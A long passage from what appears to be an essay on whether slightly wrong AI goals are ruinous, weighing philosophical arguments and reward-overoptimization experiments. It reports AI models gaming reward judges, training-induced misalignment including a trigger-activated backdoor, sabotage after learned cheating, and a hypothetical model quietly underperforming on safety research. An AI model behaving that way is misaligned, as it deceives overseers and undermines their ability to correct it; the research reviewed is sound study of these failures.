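- If humanity's own contribution has a low upper limit, common-sense utopia can be mostly great. But if good and bad things count separately, each with its own limit, a civilization spread over 10²² stars can fall below the 50% mark when the equivalent of a single star system is bad.
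- If good and bad things cancel out before the limit applies, the view really is easygoing. It has odd results, though. A million galaxies of terrible lives, exactly balanced by good ones elsewhere, would become a mostly-great future with the addition of one common-sense utopia around a single star.

A fussy view needn't treat near misses as ruinous. Suppose an agent uses 99% of 10²² star systems for what people value most and 1% for something equally bad. On one fussy view, value is proportional to resources, so the agent keeps 98% of the value. Another fussy view counts good and bad separately, with the same limit on how much each can count. On that view, the 10²⁰ bad star systems are enough to cancel out nearly everything good.

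Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that value per unit of resources probably has a heavy tail, meaning that the very best uses of matter are far better than nearly all the others. An agent whose goal mistakes one use for another might therefore fill the universe with something far less valuable than the best. But the tail results suggest that a heavy tail helps when errors are random, because an exceptionally good option then stands out even in a noisy score. A near-miss goal would miss the best uses only if it were wrong about them in particular, for example because they depend on something it leaves out.

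In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online forum thread where Moorhouse answers readers' questions, one reader accepts that most plausible moral views are fussy but disputes what follows. This reader compares society to a ship drifting through better and worse waters, and would rather improve the ship than steer for a tiny island it will probably miss. Replying to someone else, Moorhouse warns that a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value need not be barren, and might still be far better than anything people have experienced so far.

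That warning also applies to the phrase "worth almost nothing". In one of the essay's illustrations, common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on a view with no upper limit on value. By the gamble test, people should give it up for a 0.01% chance of the best feasible future. Most would surely refuse, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion is counterintuitive here. The same future scores 0.8 on the illustration's bounded views. An equally weighted average of one unbounded and two bounded views gives about 0.53, but other ways of combining the views give very different answers.

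### Five factors between 0 and 1

Moorhouse and MacAskill model the future's value as a product of independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the mean value is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, and a future at the 75th percentile has a value of only 0.034. A future at the 99.9th percentile, which they treat as the best feasible one in this model, has a value of 0.48.

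About 1.6% of the futures in this model have at least half of that value, so they count as mostly great. If we use the 99.99th percentile instead, as in the essay's definition, the best feasible value is 0.64 and the share falls to about 0.6%. Most futures therefore fall short of half, but only about 43% lose 99% or more of the best feasible value of 0.64. The almost-all reading is far from true in this model, even though nothing in the model keeps futures close to the ideal.

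The model also assumes that the factors are independent. If all five always had the same value, the mean would be about 0.17 instead of 0.03. A society that is good at securing freedom may also be good at securing happiness, so the true mean could well be between these two figures.

More importantly, a factor that can fall anywhere between 0 and 1 isn't a near miss. The average factor is only half as good as it could be, and the chance that all five are at least 0.9 is 1 in 100,000. To represent near misses, suppose that each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.9 and 1. The mean value is then 0.95 to the power of the number of factors:

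| Number of factors | Mean, factors between 0 and 1 | Mean, factors between 0.9 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 77% |
| 50 | about 10⁻¹³% | 8% |
| 90 | about 10⁻²⁵% | 1% |

With five factors, every near miss keeps at least 59% of the value, because 0.9⁵ is 0.59. With ninety, the typical near miss loses about 99%, although no single factor is below 0.9. If each factor falls between 0.99 and 1 instead, it takes about 919 factors to bring the mean value kept down to 1%.

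Treating value as a product of many factors also has an implication that is hard to accept. Consider a future that is 95% as good as possible in each of fifty respects. If value is the product of the fifty factors, this future is worth about 8% of the best one, so people should give it up for a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. Anyone who would refuse that gamble doesn't think human value is a simple product of fifty factors. They could still think each factor is critical, because value might collapse when a factor nears 0 but hardly change when it falls from 1 to 0.95.

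## Experiments on goals that machines have learned

Researchers can study the errors that training actually makes, rather than invented ones. They can train a system towards a known goal, let it optimize whatever it has learned, and measure how far it falls short of the known goal. This gives some evidence about which errors training produces and how serious they are, although nobody can yet do it with human values themselves.

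### Typical faces and top-scoring faces

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) supported her 2019 comparison with faces by showing eight unselected pictures from a website that generates photographs of people who don't exist. Almost none of the site's faces have anything obviously wrong with them, though Grace once saw one made of neon green goo. She sees forgetting boredom as a mistake someone would make when writing down human values from memory, much as a child drawing a face might forget the nose.

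Grace uses d for the distance between people's goals and the goals an AI learns from them. With a finite number of examples d won't be exactly zero, though more data makes it smaller. It could also be enormous if the AI only pretends to have learned the goal. If developers avoid that, Grace finds it plausible that d is very small. She also doesn't know how to describe a goal that is close enough to come out of training and is still an absolute disaster. (The thin spike in Cross and colleagues' proof is such a goal on paper, but they don't consider it natural.)

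Critics replied that the pictures test the wrong ability. A face generator produces images that are typical of its training examples, whereas a strong optimizer looks for the outcome with the highest score. The equivalent test would be to take a system that scores how much images resemble a face and search for the image it scores highest. In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, one of the hosts points out that doing this with dog or cat classifiers often produces weird, hallucinatory pictures. Some of the images that a classifier scores highest look like noise to a person.

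The 20-switch railway had the same problem. Random checks would almost never find the one setting with the wrong score, but an agent that compared every setting would always choose it.

Some of Grace's defenders answered that face generators don't work by maximizing a face score, and that a generator asked for its most typical face produces a normal one. This is true, but it supports Grace's argument only if future AI systems pursue their goals in the same way. An AI that imitates good outcomes would resemble the generator, but one that compares millions of plans and carries out the one with the best score would resemble the search.

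Grace said in the interview that she was unsure how relevant the maximized images were, since people will presumably choose an output that looks right over one that looks wrong. She agreed that the objection makes more sense if a system escapes human control and starts maximizing by itself.

The convincing faces are decent evidence that learned concepts rarely leave out something as big as a nose, so they count against the idea that training mostly produces crude omissions. The classifier images are evidence that a system can be right about nearly everything it normally sees and still give its top score to something worthless, which can be true even of a system whose concepts have no such omissions.

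### A reward model in place of people

The reward models that developers use to train language models allow a harder test. Asking people to judge every answer would be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) in their place and treated its "gold" scores as true value. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. Each proxy was therefore an imperfect learned copy of a known goal.

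They optimized each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. In reinforcement learning, the language model is trained to write answers with higher proxy scores. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising.

Let r be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold scores well, with the original model's average set to 0:

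- Best-of-n: αr − βr²
- Reinforcement learning: αr − βr · log r

Here α and β are positive numbers that depend on the proxy and the method. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at r = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting level of 0 at r = α/β, where the divergence is four times as large. If the score peaks when the method picks the best of 1,000 answers, it returns to 0 when the method picks the best of about 50 billion. Under the second formula, the score returns to 0 at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak.

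Both formulas eventually fall without limit, but that is an extrapolation. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to searches of up to 1,000 answers, then showed that it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, but they didn't test searches anywhere near 50 billion.

The tail calculations imply that normally distributed errors independent of true value would never make the gold score fall, so the fall suggests a different kind of error. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is extremal Goodhart, in which optimization produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training data, so the proxy learns to score them higher and continues to do so even when extra length no longer helps.

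Larger proxies and more data both improved gold scores and reduced overoptimization. Surprisingly, using a larger language model did not increase overoptimization. The gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence for a model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who expects more capable systems to exploit errors faster, but the comparison covers only two sizes, both small by today's standards.

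### More data and repeated correction

Grace's point that d shrinks with more data is probably right, but the benefits may come slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. They tested the proxies on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. The highest gold score a proxy could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This held even when they added enough noise to change a third of the labels.

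They also proved an upper bound for a simplified model in which the gold scores of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If every answer is relevant to every prompt, M comparisons can improve the average gold score by at most

σ√(2 ln(1 + 2M)).

This ceiling is about 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by only 37%. Doubling the 3.8σ ceiling would take about a trillion comparisons.

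Developers can also collect new comparisons as the language model changes, and train a new proxy on them. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that splitting the same amount of optimization into k rounds raises the final gold score in proportion to log k. Going from one round to three would then help as much as going from three to nine. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) later tested repeated rounds directly. It reports that overoptimization shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and overoptimization never disappeared completely.

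These experiments can't measure how well a proxy captures human value, because the gold score is the output of a trained model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this as their main limitation. People who compare answers sometimes choose one that only appears to be what they want. In an earlier experiment, a robotic hand trained on human feedback only looked as if it was grasping a ball. A proxy that perfectly copied such mistaken judgements would have no error in this kind of study.

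The searches are also small. Picking the best of 60,000 answers gives a divergence of about 10, while picking the best of all possible 1,000-byte plans would give about 5,500. No experiment has measured what happens when a system optimizes a learned goal far more strongly than present systems can, and none has used true human value instead of a stand-in.

### How far the gold score falls

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) give some of the clearest recent figures. They trained language models to answer medical and scientific questions using rubrics, lists of criteria for a good answer. A cheap AI judge checked each answer against the criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another company graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions, and these grades served as the gold score.

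In all six runs with the standard method, the average gold score late in training was well below the highest score the model had reached:

| Subject and model size | Highest gold score | Average over steps 400–600 | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8 billion parameters | 31.2% | 28.2% | 10% |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 27.9% | 23.2% | 17% |
| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 19.8% | 16.3% | 18% |
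| Science, 8 billion | 67.5% | 50.4% | 25% |
| Science, 4 billion | 63.2% | 41.6% | 34% |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 50.3% | 34.4% | 32% |

The smallest falls may be partly due to noise, since the highest of many noisy scores will usually be above the average even if nothing has got worse. But noise can't easily explain a fall of 17 or 22 points. In the largest science model, the gold score had dropped to about 46% by step 600, while the reward from the training judge stayed near its maximum.

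By then, this model's answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and all ran to the maximum length. The model still met many of the criteria. It did worst on the criteria for citations, which it almost never met, and next worst on those for comparisons, where it met 42%. So it had kept the outward form of a good answer and lost some of the content, which is bad but far from losing 99% of the value.

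The fall from the peak does not exactly measure the loss caused by a wrong goal. Even at its peak, the largest medical model met only 31% of the criteria by weight, probably more because the questions were hard than because its goal was wrong. But the peak may already be lower than the model would have reached if trained directly on the gold score. Separating the effect of hard questions from that of a wrong goal would require training the same model on the gold score and comparing the results.

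Yang and colleagues reduced the fall by ignoring a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, so that the model couldn't rely on the same trick every time. They also tried giving more weight to the criteria on which a model's answers differ most. With the largest medical model, performance peaked at about 31% under all three methods, then fell by 3 points with the standard method, 1.4 points with half the criteria left out and 4 points with the reweighting. The rubrics and the judge were the same each time, so the loss also depends on how the training uses them, as Turner argued.

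*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a much larger fall in a model trained on legal questions. On 320 questions that weren't used in training, its accuracy dropped by 43 percentage points. It got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers also became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. But the correlation between the reward and true accuracy was close to zero during training, so the goal the model optimized hardly counts as a near miss.

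The same experiment gives a reason not to rely on a small divergence to keep a system safe. Between steps 15 and 45, accuracy on a set of 84 questions fell from 50% to 33% while the divergence was still below 0.01.

An average score can also hide a specific failure. *CriticHack* (2026) reports that robots trained with learned visual rewards became more successful overall at tasks that depended on telling objects apart by colour or position, while one kind of mistake became more common. If such a mistake affected a critical component of human value, an improving average would not be very reassuring.

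One odd departure appears in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), where a reward model accidentally learned to give high scores to answers that contained apologies. This error added something people didn't want without leaving out anything they did. The standard fragility examples are all about missing values, but a strong optimizer could do just as much damage with an extra value if it devoted most of its resources to it.

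### How often optimizing a wrong reward backfires

Optimizing a wrong reward doesn't always make the true reward fall. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that, under conditions that cover best-of-n sampling, true reward changes direction at most once as optimization gets stronger. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. The pattern depends on how the reward's errors relate to the answers that optimization favours.

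Optimization can also raise a score without improving performance on the task. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites an AI system that was scored on how well its reasons matched the expected ones. A changed prompt raised the score from 23% to 80%, but the system had learned to copy the expected wording and was no more precise at identifying defects.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) estimated how often true reward eventually falls as a proxy for it is optimized more strongly. They used small artificial worlds, such as grids and randomly generated environments with up to 512 states. For each world, they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and made a series of proxies by gradually mixing in the other. They then optimized each proxy with increasing strength. True reward rose and later fell in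 19.3% of 30,400 cases.

That figure includes falls of any size, and some of the proxies were very different from the true reward, so it doesn't estimate how often near-miss goals are ruinous. The errors were also drawn at random rather than produced by training.

Their explanation of the falls is more useful here. In a world with finitely many states and actions, the possible policies correspond to the points of a solid with flat faces and sharp corners, and a reward function corresponds to a direction. The best policy is the corner furthest in that direction. If the direction changes slightly, the same corner is usually still the furthest, so the agent behaves as before. Once the change passes a threshold, the agent jumps to another corner, which may be much worse. Small enough errors therefore do no harm in this setting, though the threshold may be tiny if the solid has a huge number of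 corners.

The available shares for learned rewards are hard to compare. Gui and colleagues found that high-scoring answers were worse than average in only six of 65 cases, but they looked at just 32 answers per question. Yang and colleagues found a fall in all six runs after hundreds of training steps. Researchers who study overoptimization also tend to choose settings where they expect to see it. Estimating the share would require a representative sample of the rewards developers use, and nobody has taken one.

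### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

A small change to the training data can also have effects far outside the task it concerns. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant provides code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as harmful advice or claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

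They compared this with two other sets of 6,000 examples. In one, the assistant wrote secure code. In the other, it wrote the same kind of insecure code, but the user had given a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a computer security class. Neither set produced the broad misbehaviour, so the apparent reason for the insecure code mattered more than the code itself. Changes of about the same size, at least in the amount of training data, therefore had very different effects on the model.

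In another version, the assistant wrote insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. The resulting model gave misaligned answers when the trigger was present and seemed normal otherwise. A tester who didn't know the trigger would have concluded that the extra training had no effect.

Later work found a similar pattern in more realistic training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks and also began to cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage. When the training prompts presented the cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, takes such results as a sign that overoptimization can teach models something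 broader than isolated tricks as they grow and training intensifies, though this is still a hypothesis.

Small amounts of data can also reverse this misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to realign a model.

These experiments support Turner's warning that a small error in the training data may produce a large error in the goal. They are weaker evidence that near-miss goals are ruinous. The goal of having AI enslave people is far from human values, and a model that expresses it in a fifth of its answers may not have a stable goal of any kind. The main lesson for forecasters is that the probability of each kind of departure from human values can depend on details of the training data that look unimportant.

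### A flipped sign

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes probably the best-known case of a tiny mistake reversing a goal. The researchers were training a language model to continue texts in ways that people liked. A code change accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, so the model scored highest for the continuations people would like least.

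This would normally have produced gibberish. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty that kept the model's writing close to ordinary text, and the two mistakes together left it fluent. Human raters were following instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the training and noticed only after it had finished.

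This error was very small when measured by the number of characters changed in the code, and its result was about the worst possible, so on that measure the case supports the existential reading. But the new reward ranked every pair of outcomes in the opposite order, which makes the error as large as possible when measured by the difference between the goals. On that measure, the case has no bearing on near misses.

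It also resembles Yudkowsky's remark about mutating a specification, except that here the mutation really happened. We can't infer from one such accident what share of small changes to code are this harmful. Most small changes probably either stop the program from running or make no noticeable difference. A reversed goal is also easy to spot if anyone looks at the output, whereas a goal that is wrong only in unusual situations isn't.

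Suppose a model worked normally on everything except safety research, where it quietly did worse. Developers who tested it only on other work would have no reason to suspect a problem. The direct loss might be moderate, but it would matter more if the developers relied on the model to find and correct errors in its successors' goals.

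## Differences between people as a test of fragility

Nobody has run an overoptimization experiment on human values, but people already provide many examples of values that differ slightly. Two sisters might agree about nearly everything and still weigh freedom against security a little differently. If small differences are usually ruinous, this one probably is too, and each sister should dread the future the other would create with unlimited power. Carlsmith uses cases like this to ask whether the usual arguments for fragility prove too much.

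### If any difference is ruinous

Carlsmith starts from three assumptions that he finds throughout Yudkowsky's work: some agent will optimize the future extremely hard, hard optimization of a slightly wrong goal leaves almost nothing of worth, and no moral facts exist to lead different thinkers to the same goal. These assumptions apply to people as well as machines. So if your neighbour became all-powerful and optimized the galaxies for slightly different values from yours, the result should be about as worthless to you as a universe of paperclips. The same would be true of anyone else with that power, so by your own values you would be the only safe dictator.

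The same problem applies to one person over time. Reading a book, falling in love or even having a minor illness may slightly change someone's values. On these assumptions, you could trust only your present self, not the person you will be later.

Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and he says Yudkowsky doesn't either. He argues that anyone who rejects it has to give up or qualify one of the assumptions, or explain what protects people from each other.

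The universal reading implies that anyone whose values are close but not identical to yours would create a future worth almost nothing to you. It is false if even one such person, perhaps your sister, would create a future that you would value at 2% of the best possible one.

We can test the almost-all reading using the actual spread of values among people close to you. Suppose 99% of the differences between their values and yours would lead to a future worth at most 1% of the best. If you picked ten of these people at random, the chance that two or more would create a future worth more than that is only about 0.4%. Most of us would put the chance higher for our friends, which counts against the almost-all reading, but only for differences between people. The errors that training makes could follow a very different distribution.

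The existential reading could be true either way. Even if all eight billion people would create wonderful futures for each other, there could still be a ruinous goal close to theirs that no human has.

### Bliss, nothingness and rival pleasures

Some people hold the values in Yudkowsky's thought experiments. Carlsmith has friends who would accept one perfect experience repeated forever, and others who would accept experience machines, which give people ideal experiences without contact with reality. He also knows a few people who see a much weaker connection between consciousness and moral importance than Yudkowsky does. If Yudkowsky is right about what such futures are worth, and these friends wouldn't change their minds after more thought, then they are effectively paperclip maximizers relative to him.

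That would be evidence from real people for the existential reading. But it depends on Yudkowsky's verdict, which Carlsmith doesn't fully share. In a footnote to *An even deeper atheism*, he writes that he is no fan of experience machines but would give up a lot to have them instead of paperclips.

His next case is a split among utilitarians. Classical utilitarians want to maximize happiness minus suffering, while negative utilitarians want to minimize suffering. The two groups think in similar ways and share blogging communities. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would aim for bliss, while negative utilitarians would aim for an empty universe, which a classical utilitarian would consider a total loss of value.

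However, the loss is one-sided. A universe of pure bliss contains no suffering, so a strict negative utilitarian ranks it equal to an empty one. Carlsmith has since noted that people who mainly want to prevent suffering are comparatively fine with a world of paperclips, staples or rocks.

It also matters whether negative utilitarians ignore happiness or only give it less weight. Suppose the best available kind of life comes with one unit of suffering for every 10,000 units of happiness. An agent that counts suffering 1,000 times as heavily as happiness still creates such lives, because 10,000 − 1,000 is above zero. It prefers an empty universe only if it counts suffering more than 10,000 times as heavily. So in this example the classical utilitarian loses nothing if the agent overweights suffering by a factor of 1,000, but loses everything if it ignores happiness, much as with boredom.

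A subtler case, which Carl Shulman suggested to Carlsmith, involves two classical utilitarians with slightly different ideas of the best pleasure. One would fill the universe with "hedonium-1" and the other with "hedonium-2", hedonium being matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Whether each would find the other's universe worthless depends on how their ratings of possible experiences are related. If the ratings follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9, and an average experience counts as worthless, then each would value the other's favourite experience about 90% as much as their own, as with normally distributed errors in general. If their ratings differ mainly for the best experiences, each could value the other's favourite far less.

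The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, thinks that moral systems diverge at the extremes. People built all of them to fit the same familiar cases, so they agree that stealing from the poor is bad and giving to charity is good. Taken far enough, though, utilitarianism might mean covering the universe with rats on heroin, and a religious morality might mean having everyone sing songs of praise inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Alexander compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a stretch of track and then run to opposite ends of the region.

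These moralities are close if we average their disagreements over everyday choices, and then they show that close goals can ruin each other's futures. If we instead look at the largest disagreement, they were never close. (They are also theories, and someone who calls herself a utilitarian might refuse to create the rats. In that case, the theory doesn't fully describe her values.)

Selfishness raises the same problem. Bob wants pleasure for Bob and Sally wants pleasure for Sally. Their goals differ by only one name when written down, but the universe that is best for Bob may contain nothing for Sally. If we compare how they score each outcome, complete egoists are about as far apart as two agents can be, so their conflicts aren't evidence about near misses. Most people are only partly selfish and also favour their families and communities, so they fall somewhere in between.

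### "Tends to", "by default" and no qualifier at all

Later in 2024, Carlsmith wrote out several definitions of value fragility, and they differ in strength:

- Extreme optimization for slightly wrong values "tends to" lead to places that are valueless by human standards.
- If two agents have slightly different values on reflection, we should expect "by default" that a future optimized intensely for one agent will be quite low in value for the other.
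- If two value systems differ at least slightly, a future optimized intensely for one will be quite low in value according to the other.

"Tends to" describes frequency, so it needs a distribution over wrong values, which the definition doesn't supply. "By default" describes what to expect of two agents when we know nothing else about them. Someone who thought 70% of small differences were ruinous could accept both definitions and still reject the almost-all reading.

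The last definition has no qualifier, so taken literally it matches the universal reading, except that "quite low" is weaker than "worth almost nothing". Carlsmith probably didn't mean to strengthen the claim, since he introduced this version to also cover agents who never reflect on their values. One of his own examples refutes the literal claim. An agent that wants at least one paperclip to exist would be perfectly happy with the universe of an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible.

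Someone's values "on reflection" are those they would endorse after some idealized process of thinking them through. Carlsmith separates fragility from what he calls extremely non-convergent reflection, the claim that people with slightly different psychologies would end up with at least somewhat different values even after this process. Either claim can be true without the other. People might all converge on the same values even though any difference would have been disastrous, or they might never quite converge but differ only in harmless ways.

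Only the combination implies that we should be unexcited by each other's ideal futures. Let c be the chance that two similar people would reach exactly the same values on reflection, and f the chance that a remaining difference is ruinous. Then the chance that one person's ideal future is ruinous for the other is

(1 − c) · f.

This is about 5% with c = 0.95 and f = 0.99, and also 5% with c = 0 and f = 0.05. So someone who trusts 95% of similar people with the future might believe that human value is very fragile but people nearly always converge, or that people never converge but value is quite robust. These two beliefs have very different implications for an AI that doesn't reflect as people do. Human differences test fragility only through the people who would still disagree after reflection, and nobody knows who those people are.

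Carlsmith's own guesses are fairly optimistic. He expects that small variations on a single person would often end up with the same values. He also wouldn't be surprised if the futures that various people would choose on reflection were pretty great by his own standards. In the earlier essay, he writes that "tons of humans" would do far better than paperclips, both in not killing everyone and in making the future a nice place to live.

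These judgements are about futures nobody has seen, so they are weak evidence. A future could also be far better than one full of paperclips and still lose 95% of the attainable value. But if he's right about most people, the almost-all reading is false for the differences between them, unless nearly all of those differences would disappear on reflection.

### Would enough thought bring people together?

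Carlsmith calls convergence among humans a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He also thinks that some common reasons for expecting an AI's values to drift apply to people. Nate Soares of MIRI predicts that the first artificial minds will be messy tangles whose eventual goals depend on exactly how they resolve their internal tensions. Yudkowsky says that reality corrects a mind's false beliefs but not its goals. Human minds are also messy tangles, and reality doesn't correct their goals either.

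Humans have similar bodies, genes and upbringings, which must matter to some extent. But it is hard to show that these similarities are enough, because the extremal Goodhart argument applies to differences however small.

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill examine in more detail whether most people with power would come to hold the correct moral view and want to act on it. They conclude that this is unlikely even under reasonably good conditions.

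They argue that today's agreement is poor evidence of convergence, partly because people agree most about things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as health and wealth. A person who values only pleasure and a person who values only getting what one wants will both want to cure diseases. But once they have cured every disease, the first may aim for undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires left to satisfy. People also have reasons to conform. For example, the Mormon Church's president announced a revelation against plural marriage in 1890, after intense pressure from the US government.

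People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Forethought compares reflection to walking away from a shared starting point. If two people each walk 10 metres in a random direction, they end up about 13 metres apart on average, but if they each walk 100 miles, the average gap is about 127 miles. The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers to the same place, which believers in convergence dispute.

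Moral facts might do that, if any hold regardless of what people think. But Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the true moral view to strike most people as weird or even alien, so people might learn it without wanting to act on it, or avoid learning it. If there are no such facts, people who start with different intuitions have little reason to arrive at the same answer. Even two convinced classical utilitarians would have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that shared human preferences are far too weak to produce such agreement, and they compare relying on them to expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

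For the same reason, they doubt the popular view that humans would converge with each other while AIs and aliens would not. They think anything powerful enough to bring all humans to such a narrow target would probably have to come from the world itself, such as unusually strong arguments for the correct view, and so might work on AIs as well.

This is a good argument if the target is that narrow. If near misses keep most of the value, people don't need to have exactly the same goal, and their shared nature might easily bring them close enough. So the argument against convergence already assumes a good deal of fragility and can't also serve as evidence for it. Forethought's conclusion also requires a smaller loss than the almost-all reading does. It concludes that, because of people's remaining disagreements, each person's ideal future would probably lack *most* of the possible value by the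 other's standards, and a 60% loss is enough for that.

### Modest appetites and shared power

Some values saturate, meaning that a limited amount of resources satisfies them almost completely. Someone who wants a happy life among friends may have little use for a second galaxy. Saturation might protect people from each other, but Carlsmith points out that it might then also protect them from an AI whose values saturate.

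Modest wants don't help you if the agent in charge wants everything and doesn't care about you, but they help a lot if it cares even slightly. Suppose a dictator values each of the 20 billion reachable galaxies equally, and values your complete satisfaction a thousandth as much as owning them all. By giving you one galaxy, the dictator loses one part in 20 billion of the value of owning them all. If that galaxy gives you 99% of everything you could want, the dictator gains about one part in a thousand, so it gives you the galaxy. If your satisfaction instead grows in proportion to the galaxies you own, the dictator gains only a thousandth of what it loses on each galaxy it gives you, so you get nothing.

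Carlsmith later described this kind of concern for what others want as a natural way to avoid some forms of fragility, and he finds it plausible that some human values include it. If so, differences between people may make near-miss goals seem safer than they are. A training process could copy nearly everything else about human values but miss the concern that makes many differences between people harmless.

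Forethought isn't confident that people's selfish wants will run out and leave the rest of their resources for others. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn some $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Some selfish wants may never run out, such as a wish to collect galaxies or to have ever more shrines to oneself.

Another reply is that nobody has to optimize so hard. Carlsmith observes that people have never had to find out what their neighbours would do with absolute power, and that societies have deliberately arranged this through checks and balances. He has since suggested that an AI with slightly wrong ideas of helpfulness and honesty might behave much like one with the right ideas until it searches very hard. This reply removes a premise of the argument for disaster, but it doesn't affect the three readings,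 since each is about what happens when optimization is strong.

Sharing power among many agents isn't enough by itself either, because some of them have to want something good. Carlsmith imagines one AI that wants paperclips, another that wants staples and a third that wants thumbtacks, and asks how much better their shared universe would be than one full of paperclips.

Sharing works very well among people with modest values and badly among people who each want as much as possible of something different. The 20 billion reachable galaxies amount to more than two for every person alive. But suppose 100 equally powerful factions each want to maximize their own kind of hedonium and find the other 99 kinds worthless. If they divide the galaxies equally, each faction loses 99% of the value it could have had.

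Trade can improve on an equal division when people want different things. In one of Forethought's examples, people with common-sense values get the Milky Way and total utilitarians get all the other galaxies, and both sides are nearly as well off as they could be. Groups can also create goods that serve two sets of values at once, such as a society whose members are both blissful and wise.

Two people with nearly the same values can gain less from bargaining than two people with little in common. Annie and Bob both care about worship but follow different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie probably has more to gain from a deal with Claudia than from one with Bob, because she and Bob want the same resources for incompatible purposes. The hedonium factions have the same problem.

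Forethought still considers trade the most promising route to a future with at least half of the best feasible value, provided that some people with power reach the right view and act on it. Threats could undermine this route. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless those who do care give in to their demands, and even a few threats carried out could destroy much of the value. Concentrated power would also make it less likely that anyone powerful holds the right view. After weighing all this, MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5–10% of what it could be, up from his earlier estimate of below 1%.

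Matthew Barnett, commenting on *An even deeper atheism*, uses population growth to test the worry about other people's values. Barnett accepts that people would probably fare badly if every powerful agent were indifferent to them. But if each additional agent with different values made things worse for us, population growth would be bad for the people already alive, and Barnett doubts that anyone would be better off, selfishly, on an Earth with 800 million people instead of 8 billion. Barnett applies the same reasoning to a world of 80 billion human-level agents, 90% of them AIs, but adds that it could go very badly if the AIs were warlike or formed a coalition against humans.

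This is a good objection to the idea that we lose out whenever our share of power shrinks. When a population grows from 800 million to 8 billion, each person's average share falls to a tenth, but a larger economy can still make everyone richer. It's a much weaker objection to the claim that value is fragile, because none of the extra people has the power to reshape the universe, and they trade, obey laws and mostly care a little about each other.

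## Which reading each argument for catastrophe needs

Shah and Wentworth disagreed about whether machines can learn human concepts, but Shah was predicting what would happen, while Wentworth was asking what anyone could verify. Wentworth considered a design that nobody can verify "completely useless for AI safety". He would just call a system "AI" if it happened to be safe but nobody could establish this beforehand or check it afterwards.

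The existential reading is enough for Wentworth's purpose, because a single ruinous goal that could pass the developers' checks rules out a guarantee. A forecast like Shah's also needs probabilities. Some other arguments for catastrophe rely on different premises and don't need human value to be fragile.

### Bridges and guarantees

A third participant objected that AI safety research is meant to save the world, and verification is only a means to that. Wentworth replied with a story about an engineer responsible for the safety of the world's largest bridge. An assistant has studied millions of earlier bridges and reports that a scaled-up standard design will probably stand. Wentworth wouldn't go ahead without simulations, because a bridge so much larger than the others might fail in a way that can't be predicted from their record.

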